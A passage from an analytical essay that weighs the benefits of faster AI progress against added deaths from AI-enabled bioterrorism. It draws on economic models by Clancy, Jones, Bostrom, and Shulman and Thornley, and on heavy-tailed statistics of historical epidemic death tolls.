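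AI's share falls to about 9% after correcting for the fact that more people will be alive in 74 years to benefit from today's science. If half of AI's gains come from models that already exist, a delay would affect only 4% or 5%. That still exceeds the 3% needed to offset 303,000 added deaths, but not the 10% needed to offset 982,000. Acemoglu's estimate is also for the United States, and the gains may take much longer to reach poorer countries.

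The timing of the danger matters less. In Clancy's model, the time of perils starts in 15 years, but AI misuse may already be a threat. When he moves the start to next year in his simpler model, the break-even risk falls by about 15%. Every required share would then rise by about a sixth, to nearly 12% for 982,000 deaths.

Including extinction risk changes the result for AI even more than it does for science. If a year of AI progress brought a tenth of science's benefits but all of the extinction risk from engineered pathogens, a delay would be justified if the future were worth about 1,900 world-years on the superforecasters' figures, or ten on the experts'. If AI brought a tenth of both the benefits and the risk, the original thresholds of 19,000 and 95 world-years would still apply. Nobody has estimated AI's share of this extinction risk, and Righetti's model doesn't cover extinction.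 The experts' figure is based on only the seven people who answered the closing survey.

One of Clancy's reassurances about pausing science doesn't apply to delaying AI. He gives a 50% chance that a pause in science would come too late, partly because AI may soon help attackers use what scientists have already published. In that case attackers would still need further AI progress, so delaying AI could still postpone the danger. Removing the 50% factor from his calculation doubles the 6% to about 12%.

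### Whether a delay shortens the danger

The required shares assume that a one-year delay removes one year of danger. Whether it does depends on when the danger starts and what ends it. Suppose that without a delay the danger would last from 2027 to 2037 and add 12,000 deaths a year, or 120,000 in total.

| What a one-year delay in AI does | Dangerous period | Total added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Postpones the start, while defences arrive on schedule | 2028 to 2037 | 108,000 |
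| Postpones both the danger and the defences | 2028 to 2038 | 120,000 |
| Postpones only the defences, because existing models are already dangerous | 2027 to 2038 | 132,000 |

Only the first row matches the calculation above. In the second row, the delay saves almost no one and postpones the benefits, so AI progress would be worthwhile even if its required share were zero. In the third row, the delay loses lives as well as benefits.

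The third row is possible because attackers keep the models they already have. Clancy finds that when a pause cannot delay the time of perils, science is worth having at any level of risk, since pausing it only removes the benefits. The laboratory trial is evidence against this row, but only for novices using models from mid-2025. A delay could also postpone the start of the time of perils by less than a year. If developers outside the agreement continued and the danger arrived only six months later than it otherwise would, the delay would avoid 6,000 deaths at a rate of 12,000 added deaths a year, and the required share would halve to 0.06%.

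The second row represents the case for getting through the danger quickly. Clancy takes the idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2020 that in some economic models faster growth shortens the period in which technology threatens civilisation. As evidence, Clancy argues that science responds quickly to frightening diseases. US funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again when the government feared bioterrorism, and about 5% of the scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. The biorisk experts also seem to expect the danger to pass, because their forecasts imply a yearly risk that falls sharply after 2050, though the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts barely changes.

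He also offers a simple model in which large organisations, which mostly defend, get each new technology T years before small groups do. If a fixed share s of new technologies is protective and a share o is dangerous, then

protective ÷ dangerous technologies in use = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

where g is the yearly growth in the number of technologies. With a 20-year lead, raising g from 2% to 3% improves the ratio by 22%. Faster progress helps because the same lead in years then covers more technologies.

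AI weakens this argument by shortening the lead. If it gave small groups immediate access to half of the technologies they would otherwise have to wait for, the same increase in g would improve the ratio by only 8%. Open-weight models cut the lead in AI itself to about six months. The model behind the argument also counts every technology equally, although one pathogen that no vaccine stops could outweigh many protective inventions.

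Defences can justify faster progress by reducing the danger, even if they don't end it. With a 2% yearly chance that the world changes completely, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average. If the danger adds 12,000 deaths a year, a year of progress that permanently cut it by 2% would save 240 lives a year, or 12,000 over 50 years. That would offset the deaths from starting the danger a year early. Clancy assumes that a year of science would cut the danger by only 0.26%, about an eighth of what is needed. If the danger lasted ten years instead of 50, the cut would have to be 10%.

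Some defences don't depend on frontier AI. With existing technology, governments can stockpile masks, monitor waste water and require companies to screen DNA orders, and they could continue doing so during a delay. That would put the world in the first row of the table, or in a better position if the delay prompted governments to work faster. If they finished in 2035 instead of 2037, the dangerous period would last seven years and the delay would avoid 36,000 deaths. Vaccines and treatments that only a more capable model could design would arrive later.

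In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy gives an example in which delaying AI would be a mistake. He imagines that faster science makes genetic engineering cheap enough for anyone to misuse in year 9 instead of year 10, and that an AI able to explain how to counter the misuse arrives in year 10. The world is then exposed for one year, and delaying the AI until year 11 would make it two.

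## How much risk of death faster growth is worth

Clancy calculates a break-even risk by weighing engineered pandemics against small gains, such as a 0.25% rise in income. AI might bring much larger gains. Economists have asked what chance of death a society should accept in exchange for 10% annual growth. They were considering an AI that wipes out humanity, rather than terrorists using AI, but much of their reasoning also applies to misuse because people who die lose their future whatever kills them.

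### A one-time gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that must decide once whether to adopt a powerful AI. With probability δ, everyone dies immediately. Otherwise consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Society should accept the gamble if

(1 − δ) × utility with growth > utility without it

Utility is a number for how good people's lives are, added up over time, with later years counting for less and death counting as zero. Rearranging gives the break-even risk:

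δ* = 1 − (utility without growth ÷ utility with growth)

Jones takes the value of life from US data. A figure of $10 million per statistical life implies that a year of life today is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

The simplest assumption is logarithmic utility, as in Clancy's model, where a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone. With Jones's discount rate of 2% a year, total utility is 350 with ordinary growth and 550 with 10% growth. The break-even risk is 1 − 350/550, or 36%, so a society with these values should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. Jones reports 35% because his formula differs slightly from a logarithm.

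### When extra consumption loses value faster

Most people would probably refuse that gamble, perhaps partly because the value of extra consumption falls faster than logarithmic utility implies. Economists describe this with a parameter, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher when the value falls faster. The table, calculated from Jones's formulas, shows the utility of a year of life at different levels of consumption, on a scale where a year today counts as 6.

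| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Double | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. The break-even risk for 10% growth then falls from 35% to 4.9%, and it falls to 1.9% if γ is 3. An AI that immediately delivered unlimited consumption would justify a risk of 7.1% if γ is 2 and 2.6% if γ is 3. These limits are low partly because ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring much of the gain anyway.

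With logarithmic utility, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get unlimited consumption at once. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

In a second version of the model, the risk comes every year that society uses the AI, which is closer to how misuse works. Society should continue as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

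Here Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of people's consumption at the time. This value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less compared with staying alive. If γ is 2, doubling consumption raises the value from 6 to 13, even though the year itself is barely better. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the total risk has reached 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, by which time people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, whatever γ is, because 2% times today's value of 6 is 12%, more than the 10% growth.

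For small gains, γ hardly affects the break-even risk, because Jones fits every version to the same value of life today. That risk is the gain divided by six. If a year of frontier progress permanently raised consumption by 0.1%, it would justify a risk of death of about 1 in 6,000, or 1.4 million deaths if the US ratio held worldwide. But after a one-year delay, consumption eventually catches up. If people lose 0.1% of their consumption for only one year, while each victim loses about 40 years of life, the break-even falls to about 35,000 deaths. Righetti's central values imply about 22,500 added deaths a year, which is uncomfortably close to that break-even.

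Adding up very large gains in dollars overstates their value, by an amount that depends heavily on γ. A tenfold rise in consumption gives each person nine extra years' worth of today's consumption every year. In terms of utility, that rise is worth only 2.3 years' worth if γ is 1, and 0.9 if γ is 2. An analyst who includes a small chance of explosive growth in G should therefore divide the dollar figure for that growth by four to ten.

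### Why longer lives are different

If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even risk with 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3. The increase is large because extra consumption adds less to people's lives as they get richer, whereas a healthy year at 110 can be as good as one at 50. Jones says longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy.

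Halving the death rate in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If future years are discounted at 1% a year, the increase is from 50 years to about 67. A person could then take a 25% risk of immediate death and still expect 50 discounted years. Longer life therefore accounts for nearly all of the 29%, and 10% growth adds only a few percentage points.

Halving the death rate is a bold assumption, though. The LEAP panel's forecasts of US life expectancy in 2100 differ by only ten years between rapid and slow AI progress. By the same arithmetic, those ten years justify a risk of about 6% for the whole difference between the two scenarios, not for one year of progress.

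### Disasters with survivors

Jones's rule treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is 10% in both cases. To apply the rule to an epidemic, an analyst can replace δ with each person's chance of being killed by it. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million of the world's 8.3 billion people gives each person a risk of 0.0003%.

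The substitution leaves out what happens to the survivors. They may lose relatives, income, schooling and health, whereas extinction leaves nobody to suffer such losses. But in Jones's model, a society that loses a tenth of its people stays a tenth smaller forever, while a real population can recover. Survivors can also tighten controls after the first disaster. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse than an equal number of expected deaths, which would justify a stricter risk limit for extinction than for an epidemic.

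The 35% and 4.9% limits don't apply to misuse, because Jones pairs the risk with enormous gains. He reasons that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. But a less powerful AI can enable misuse. A model that helps an attacker troubleshoot an experiment may add only 0.1% to output, so it justifies far less risk.

How much risk someone should accept also depends on income. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept only 0.8%. The formula fails for poorer people. At a sixth of US consumption, roughly the world average, it gives a year of life an absurdly low value, less than a fifth of a year's consumption. An analyst of global risks would have to fit the formula separately to each country.

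### Paying to reduce the risk

A society can also spend money to make AI safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the usual value of $10 million per statistical life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is $85,000, but people could spread the payment over the decade or two before the danger arrives. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

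How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's central case, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. If only the interests of people alive today count, the best policy even at that price is to spend 15.8% of output each year for the decade.

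Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other uncertain values widely.

| | People alive today only | Some weight on future people | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of output | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations that justify at least 1% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| Simulations that justify nothing | 33% | 15% | 13% |

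Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In the central case, this is true when the ten-year risk is below about 0.3%. Righetti's 22,500 added deaths a year amount to a ten-year risk of about 0.003% for the average person, a hundredth of that threshold. At $10 million per life, eliminating this risk would be worth about $9 billion a year to Americans, or 0.03% of US output. The conclusion that governments should spend at least 1% of output therefore can't be applied to bioterrorism by lone attackers.

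Some spending on biosecurity could still be worthwhile. Jones's cut-off assumes that reducing the risk is extraordinarily expensive, but many defences against epidemics would cost a tiny fraction of a year's output.

### A case that doesn't need distant generations

Shulman and Thornley estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a package of such defences would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. The package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety.

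They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. They judge that the package would lower this by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is ordinary benefit-cost analysis:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
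- Among 330 million Americans, that is about 181,500 expected lives saved.
- At $7 million each, a deliberately low value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if future generations are given no weight. The benefits are over 20 times the costs with a more usual value of life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely.

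The weakest number is the reduction in risk, which they don't calculate. They argue only that the reduction needed is small. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of their estimated risk. But that estimate draws on Ord's figures, which are high compared with many forecasts. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

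Their argument about pandemics is stronger. One study estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, so the yearly chance of one is about 1%. Preventing one in five would cut that chance by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost less than that, so if they were this effective, they would pay for themselves without relying on any forecast about AI. Any protection against AI-enabled attacks would be an additional benefit at no extra cost.

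Shulman and Thornley contrast this with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Such a policy could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, very cautious regulation could deprive people of new medicines. They argue that voters would reject such a policy, and they expect one based on ordinary benefit-cost analysis to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much. Their argument supports spending on safeguards but gives little direct support to a one-year delay.

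### Counting the people who die while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also sets future generations aside, but his conclusion is much less favourable to delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he argues that an AI far more capable than humans could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

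His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. This is Jones's rule with years of life in place of utility. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

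The 97% limit depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one today. At a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, which lowers the limit to 44%. The limit falls much further if superintelligence might not defeat ageing. With a 1% chance of success and no other benefits, it is 25% without discounting and 0.8% at the 3% rate. Few people can be confident about that chance, and the discount rate is partly a moral choice.

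Besides launching immediately or never, developers can usually delay, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the AI safer. The table gives some of the results without discounting, from the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong.

| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
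| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, waiting that year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during the year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also causes a loss of 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, so the best wait is short. If the initial risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points, and the loss is only 1.25 points.

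Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished superintelligence to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until one exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. On this view, a year spent waiting now would be better spent waiting then. The argument is weaker for misuse, because many defences don't need a finished superintelligence and attackers can do harm with less capable models.

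In his calculation, misuse is mainly a reason to hurry. He worries that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, so that more people die during a pause. In one of his scenarios, doubling the yearly death rate shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. But doubling it would mean about 200 million more deaths a year, thousands of times Righetti's estimate, so misuse on the scale Righetti estimates would barely change how long the best pause lasts.

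But the deaths from waiting could easily outweigh the deaths from misuse. If a one-year delay in AI progress also delayed the end of nearly all deaths by a year, 62 million people would die who could have lived. Even a 1-in-2,800 chance of that would match the 22,500 added deaths. The chance would have to be about 2% to match the LEAP panel's 1.4 million a year from all AI causes. Both figures hold only if treatments reach everyone immediately, which no medicine has ever done.

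### Replies to Bostrom

Even for people who care mainly about survival, how much AI risk is worth accepting can depend on whose survival counts. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that people who valued only their own survival should accept more. Bostrom's conclusions therefore depend heavily on his choice to count only existing people, which most of his critics attack.

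One reader on LessWrong objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of ethics, not the view he would endorse overall. He added that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for elderly parents favours haste. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis, which he has not written. That is a large omission, because many people who care little about distant generations would still object if there were none.

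Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a faint hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out if they had. This is a persuasive argument against betting on faint hopes, though Bostrom could answer that the hope is no longer faint. A third reader defended the focus on living people, pointing out that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

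Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and says he finds it abhorrent under present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's advice on the early stages, which he favours speeding up in many of his scenarios, better than it fits the rest of his advice. Bostrom also says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The comparison with surgery fits misuse worst of all. A surgical patient accepts a risk of death for the chance of a longer life, so the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk of extinction can also be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, his simplest rule would allow a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity, because the survivors would live long enough to raise average life expectancy. An epidemic caused by misuse would also kill some people and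 leave others to enjoy the gains, so average life expectancy could rise even though the victims never agreed to the risk.

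## How rare, very large disasters change the average

Most of the calculations so far multiply a probability by an average death toll, often Righetti's 2.5 million per epidemic. A few years of records give a reliable average for car accidents, but the average for epidemics depends mainly on events so rare that the record may not contain one. Different assumptions about those events can change expected deaths more than a hundredfold, even if the probability of an epidemic stays the same.

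### The tail exponent

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, very large events make up much or all of the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If every event kills at least m people, the chance that an event kills more than x is

P(toll > x) = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the toll rises. If α is 2, a toll ten times as high is 100 times less likely. If α is 1, it is ten times less likely, and if α is 0.5, only about three times less likely. When α is 1 or less and the toll has no upper limit, the mean is infinite.

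Epidemics can have heavy tails because they grow by multiplication. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases has about 5,800 new cases in its tenth round of infection if each case infects 1.5 others, and about 102,000 if each infects two. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) calls it a paradox that growth rates stay within a modest range while the death tolls they produce have no definable average.

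The following illustrative example uses the 2025 biorisk survey's figure for the added annual risk of an event that kills at least 100,000 people, which is 1.2 percentage points. It assumes that death tolls follow a Pareto distribution that stops at 8 billion.

| α | Chance that an event kills over 1 million | Median toll | Mean toll | Expected added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 140,000 | 200,000 | 2,400 |
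| 1 | 10% | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 13,500 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 400,000 | 28 million | 340,000 |

The yearly probability is the same in every row and the median toll rises less than threefold, but expected deaths rise about 140-fold. When α is 0.5, fewer than one event in 150 kills more than a billion people, yet those events account for about 65% of expected deaths. The probability of such an event in a given year is about 1 in 13,000.

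Attacks would be too rare for anyone to estimate α by observing them. At a probability of 1.2% a year, five attacks would take about 400 years. Even five might be too few, because the chance that none of them killed more than a million people would be 59% if α were 1 and 15% if α were 0.5.

The mean also depends on how the analyst treats the upper limit. A Pareto distribution with α at 0.5 and no limit puts about 0.35% of events above 8 billion deaths. The table leaves those events out. If the analyst instead counts each of them as killing everyone, the mean toll doubles to 56 million.

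### The same effect in a published estimate

Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year is a median, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If his simulations followed a lognormal distribution, an analyst could recover the mean from those three numbers:

σ = ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29 = 1.68

mean = 14,000 × e^(σ²/2) = about 58,000

Here σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale, where a 90% range is 3.29σ wide. The mean is four times the median. About 80% of the simulations would fall below the mean, and the top 5%, which the published range leaves out, would account for half of it.

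This is more than twice the earlier estimate of 26,000, which left out uncertainty about the yearly risk. The same calculation raises his baseline from 2,000 to about 8,000 deaths a year, so the added deaths rise from 12,000 to about 50,000. At $10 million per death, the cost of those added deaths rises from $120 billion to about $500 billion a year.

The lognormal fits only roughly, because the published range extends further above the median than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. Fitting the curve only to the two ends of the range gives a mean of 79,000. Righetti could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the mean of his simulations.

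### What past epidemics suggest

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people, but the mean was 4.9 million. Four of the epidemics (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 flu and HIV/AIDS) caused 82% of the deaths.

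"Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases" (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates a tail exponent of about 0.62 for epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, which would make the mean infinite if deaths had no upper limit. Because an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, the paper caps the model at the world's population, then 7.7 billion. The capped model gives a mean of 20.1 million deaths for these epidemics, compared with 13.9 million in the raw record. The raw average is lower because no recorded epidemic came close to the cap.

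The exponent stayed below 1 when Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%. But the statistical error is large because the data include only 72 epidemics, about 25 of them above the threshold. In the illustrative example, an exponent of 0.62 gives about 140,000 expected deaths a year. Moving their estimate of the exponent by up to one standard error in either direction gives between about 20,000 and 430,000.

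*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution fits the full set better than a power law. The power law fits equally well only for the 21 epidemics with more than 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also keeps rising as the minimum death toll for inclusion is raised, as it would if the data were lognormal.

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean even without an upper limit, but that mean can still be very large. The lognormal curve that Corral fitted, cut off at the same 7.7 billion, implies a mean of about 30 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, which is 50% higher than Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Both distributions put the mean well above the recorded average, so the choice between them matters less to an analyst than to a statistician.

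*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It reports an exponent of 0.71 for intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. An analyst shouldn't use this exponent for total deaths, because a long, mild epidemic can kill as many people as a short, severe one.

They also found that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu has varied about sevenfold since 1600. At the rate of outbreaks in 2000–2019, an epidemic that intense would occur about every 400 years on average. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the average gap would shrink to 127 years.

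*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues that the mean of such a distribution is so far into the tail that people almost never observe it, and that forecasters should predict other things. Benefit-cost analysis still needs a mean, but forecasters can help estimate it by giving probabilities for two death-toll thresholds instead of one. The experts in the 2025 survey put the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament implied about 0.03% for an engineered pathogen that kills 80 million. A tenfold fall in probability over an 800-fold rise in deaths corresponds to an α of about 0.34, an even heavier tail than Cirillo and Taleb found. The two panels answered different questions in different years, so this figure only illustrates the method. One panel answering both questions would give a better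 estimate.

### Extrapolating to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extended a power law far beyond any recorded attack. Earlier research had found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons. If every attack kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is

5,000,000,000^(−0.5) = 0.000014

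If there is one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that a disaster of this size would eventually lead to extinction, the yearly extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare, using an exponent of 0.41 based on past wars, gives 0.5 in a million.

The terrorism estimate makes the questionable assumption that every bioterrorism incident belongs on the curve. The data that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite include 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, and only one of them, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone. If only one incident in 42 belongs on the curve, the extinction risk falls to about 1 in 30 million a year.

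Other methods give much higher figures. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference, the median participant gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. That is roughly 0.02% a year, more than a hundred times the power-law estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their own extrapolation "naive". They consider the historical models conservative because past attacks don't reflect future technology, which they expect to be the main source of risk.

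Their argument about priorities doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the exponent is small, most expected deaths come from rare catastrophes, so preventing the worst attacks may save more lives than preventing typical ones. They point out that most deaths from terrorism in the United States happened on a single day, 11 September 2001. An average over the previous decade would have badly underestimated the danger.

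### Objections to using the historical tail

The records are short and uncertain. Estimates for the Black Death, the largest event in Cirillo and Taleb's data, range from 75 million to 200 million deaths, and any larger toll is an extrapolation. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive, a pandemic would kill most of humanity at least once every 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would have to be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense epidemic in their data.

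The average also depends on whether past disasters are measured by the number of people killed or by the share of the population killed. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, which would be 2.7 billion today. Using shares makes past disasters count as much larger, but it assumes that modern medicine and sanitation would make no difference.

Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. Evolution may select against the deadliest pathogens, because killing hosts often limits a pathogen's spread, and an attacker could choose or alter a pathogen to avoid that trade-off. But many attackers, especially the lone individuals in Righetti's model, would cause smaller epidemics than nature does. An analyst can't determine from historical data alone which effect is larger.

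Even a very dangerous disease would have trouble reaching everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that some populations are remote, a few people may be genetically resistant, and people would try to detect and treat the disease. But they also note that some Native American peoples lost 86% to 98% of their population after contact with Europeans. Those peoples had no immunity and often faced several new diseases at once, so their losses show that one population can be nearly wiped out, but not that a single disease could do the same worldwide.

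People's responses can also reduce an epidemic's death toll. Marani and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that, in some countries, COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people without restrictions and other public health measures. They excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, so their exponent describes a world without those defences. The next table shows how the illustrative example changes if such defences lower the largest possible death toll.

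| Largest possible toll | Expected added deaths a year, α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2,400 | 13,500 | 340,000 |
| 800 million | 2,400 | 10,800 | 107,000 |
| 80 million | 2,400 | 8,000 | 34,000 |

Limiting the worst attack to 80 million deaths would cut the expected death toll by nine-tenths if α is 0.5, as much as preventing nine attacks out of ten. If α is 2, it would barely reduce the toll.

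For the same reason, a safeguard that reduces the probability of an epidemic by some percentage may not reduce expected deaths by the same percentage. The experts in the 2025 survey expected one package of safeguards to remove 89% of the added risk. Suppose the attackers who got past it were unusually capable, and their epidemics killed four times as many people on average. The package would then prevent only 56% of the added deaths.

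### The dismal theorem

Expected deaths are always finite because the population is. The amount that a society should pay to avoid a catastrophe may have no such limit. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called this result the "dismal theorem". Its argument has four steps:

1. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst must know how widely the possible losses are spread, and can only estimate that spread from a limited number of observations.
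2. Allowing for error in the estimate makes the tail heavier. A bell curve with a known spread has a thin tail, but one with an uncertain spread becomes a Student's t distribution, whose tail follows a power law.
3. The poorer people become, the more they value each extra unit of consumption. In Weitzman's model, that value rises exponentially with the scale of the disaster, while the probability falls only as a power of it.
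4. The expected value of one extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however many observations the analyst has, as long as the number is finite.

Weitzman removes the infinity by setting a level of consumption below which people die, which he ties to the value of a statistical life. If preventing a death is worth 100 years of consumption, and γ (the rate at which extra consumption loses value) is 2, that level is about 1% of today's consumption. If he uses 1,000 years, because the loss of a civilisation may be worse than the deaths of its members, the level is 0.1%. His theorem is that as this value of life rises without limit, so does the value of the extra unit.

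Weitzman thinks replacing infinity with a large number doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on where the analyst cuts off the distribution. The illustrative example has a milder version of this problem, since two ways of handling death tolls above 8 billion gave means of 28 million and 56 million. Weitzman exempts risks that can affect only a small part of a society's wealth, which probably covers most cyberattacks, including the $150 billion worm.

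William Nordhaus, another economist who studies climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he first objects to the assumption that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 billion. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

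The tail must also be heavy enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if

γ > 1 + the tail exponent for falls in consumption

In a study of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods, but the estimated tail exponents were mostly between 2.3 and 4.5. If the exponent is 3, γ would have to be above 4, and economists rarely use values that high. But these data cover wars, revolutions and commodity crashes, not a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, so they don't rule out a heavier tail for biological disasters.

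*Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used models of climate damage. Two of the models didn't support the theorem, and the third supported it only at low discount rates.

Nordhaus's most useful point for AI policy is that we can sometimes identify the best policy even when the expected loss is infinite. If no policy can prevent the largest asteroid impacts, they add the same loss to every option and don't affect the comparison. The same is true of natural pandemics that would happen with or without AI, so a decision about delaying AI depends on the tail of the risk that AI adds.

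He also separates "strong tail dominance", in which the best policy keeps changing as the analyst includes ever rarer events, from "weak tail dominance", in which it eventually settles. For example, planners might require buildings to stand 100 metres from a fault because of earthquakes expected once a century. If the required distance keeps growing without limit as they include earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000, and so on, there is no best distance. Estimates of pandemic deaths can show at most weak tail dominance, because the toll can't exceed the world's population. Jones's model also limits the loss of utility, because it assigns death a utility of zero. The loss could again be unlimited if the analyst adds the value of the long-run future and puts no limit on it.

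### When the gains are heavy-tailed too

The gains from AI may also have a heavy tail, because a small chance of ending ageing or of explosive economic growth could account for most of the average gain. Leaving out either the extreme gains or the extreme losses biases the comparison.

A pandemic could in principle kill 8 billion people, but a one-year delay in medical progress could lead to at most 62 million deaths, the number that occur in a year. The largest possible medical gain must therefore be about 130 times as likely as the largest possible loss to balance it. In the illustrative example with α at 0.5, AI adds 340,000 expected deaths a year. A one-year delay would lead to as many expected deaths if there were about a 0.55% chance that it held back medical advances that would prevent nearly all deaths.

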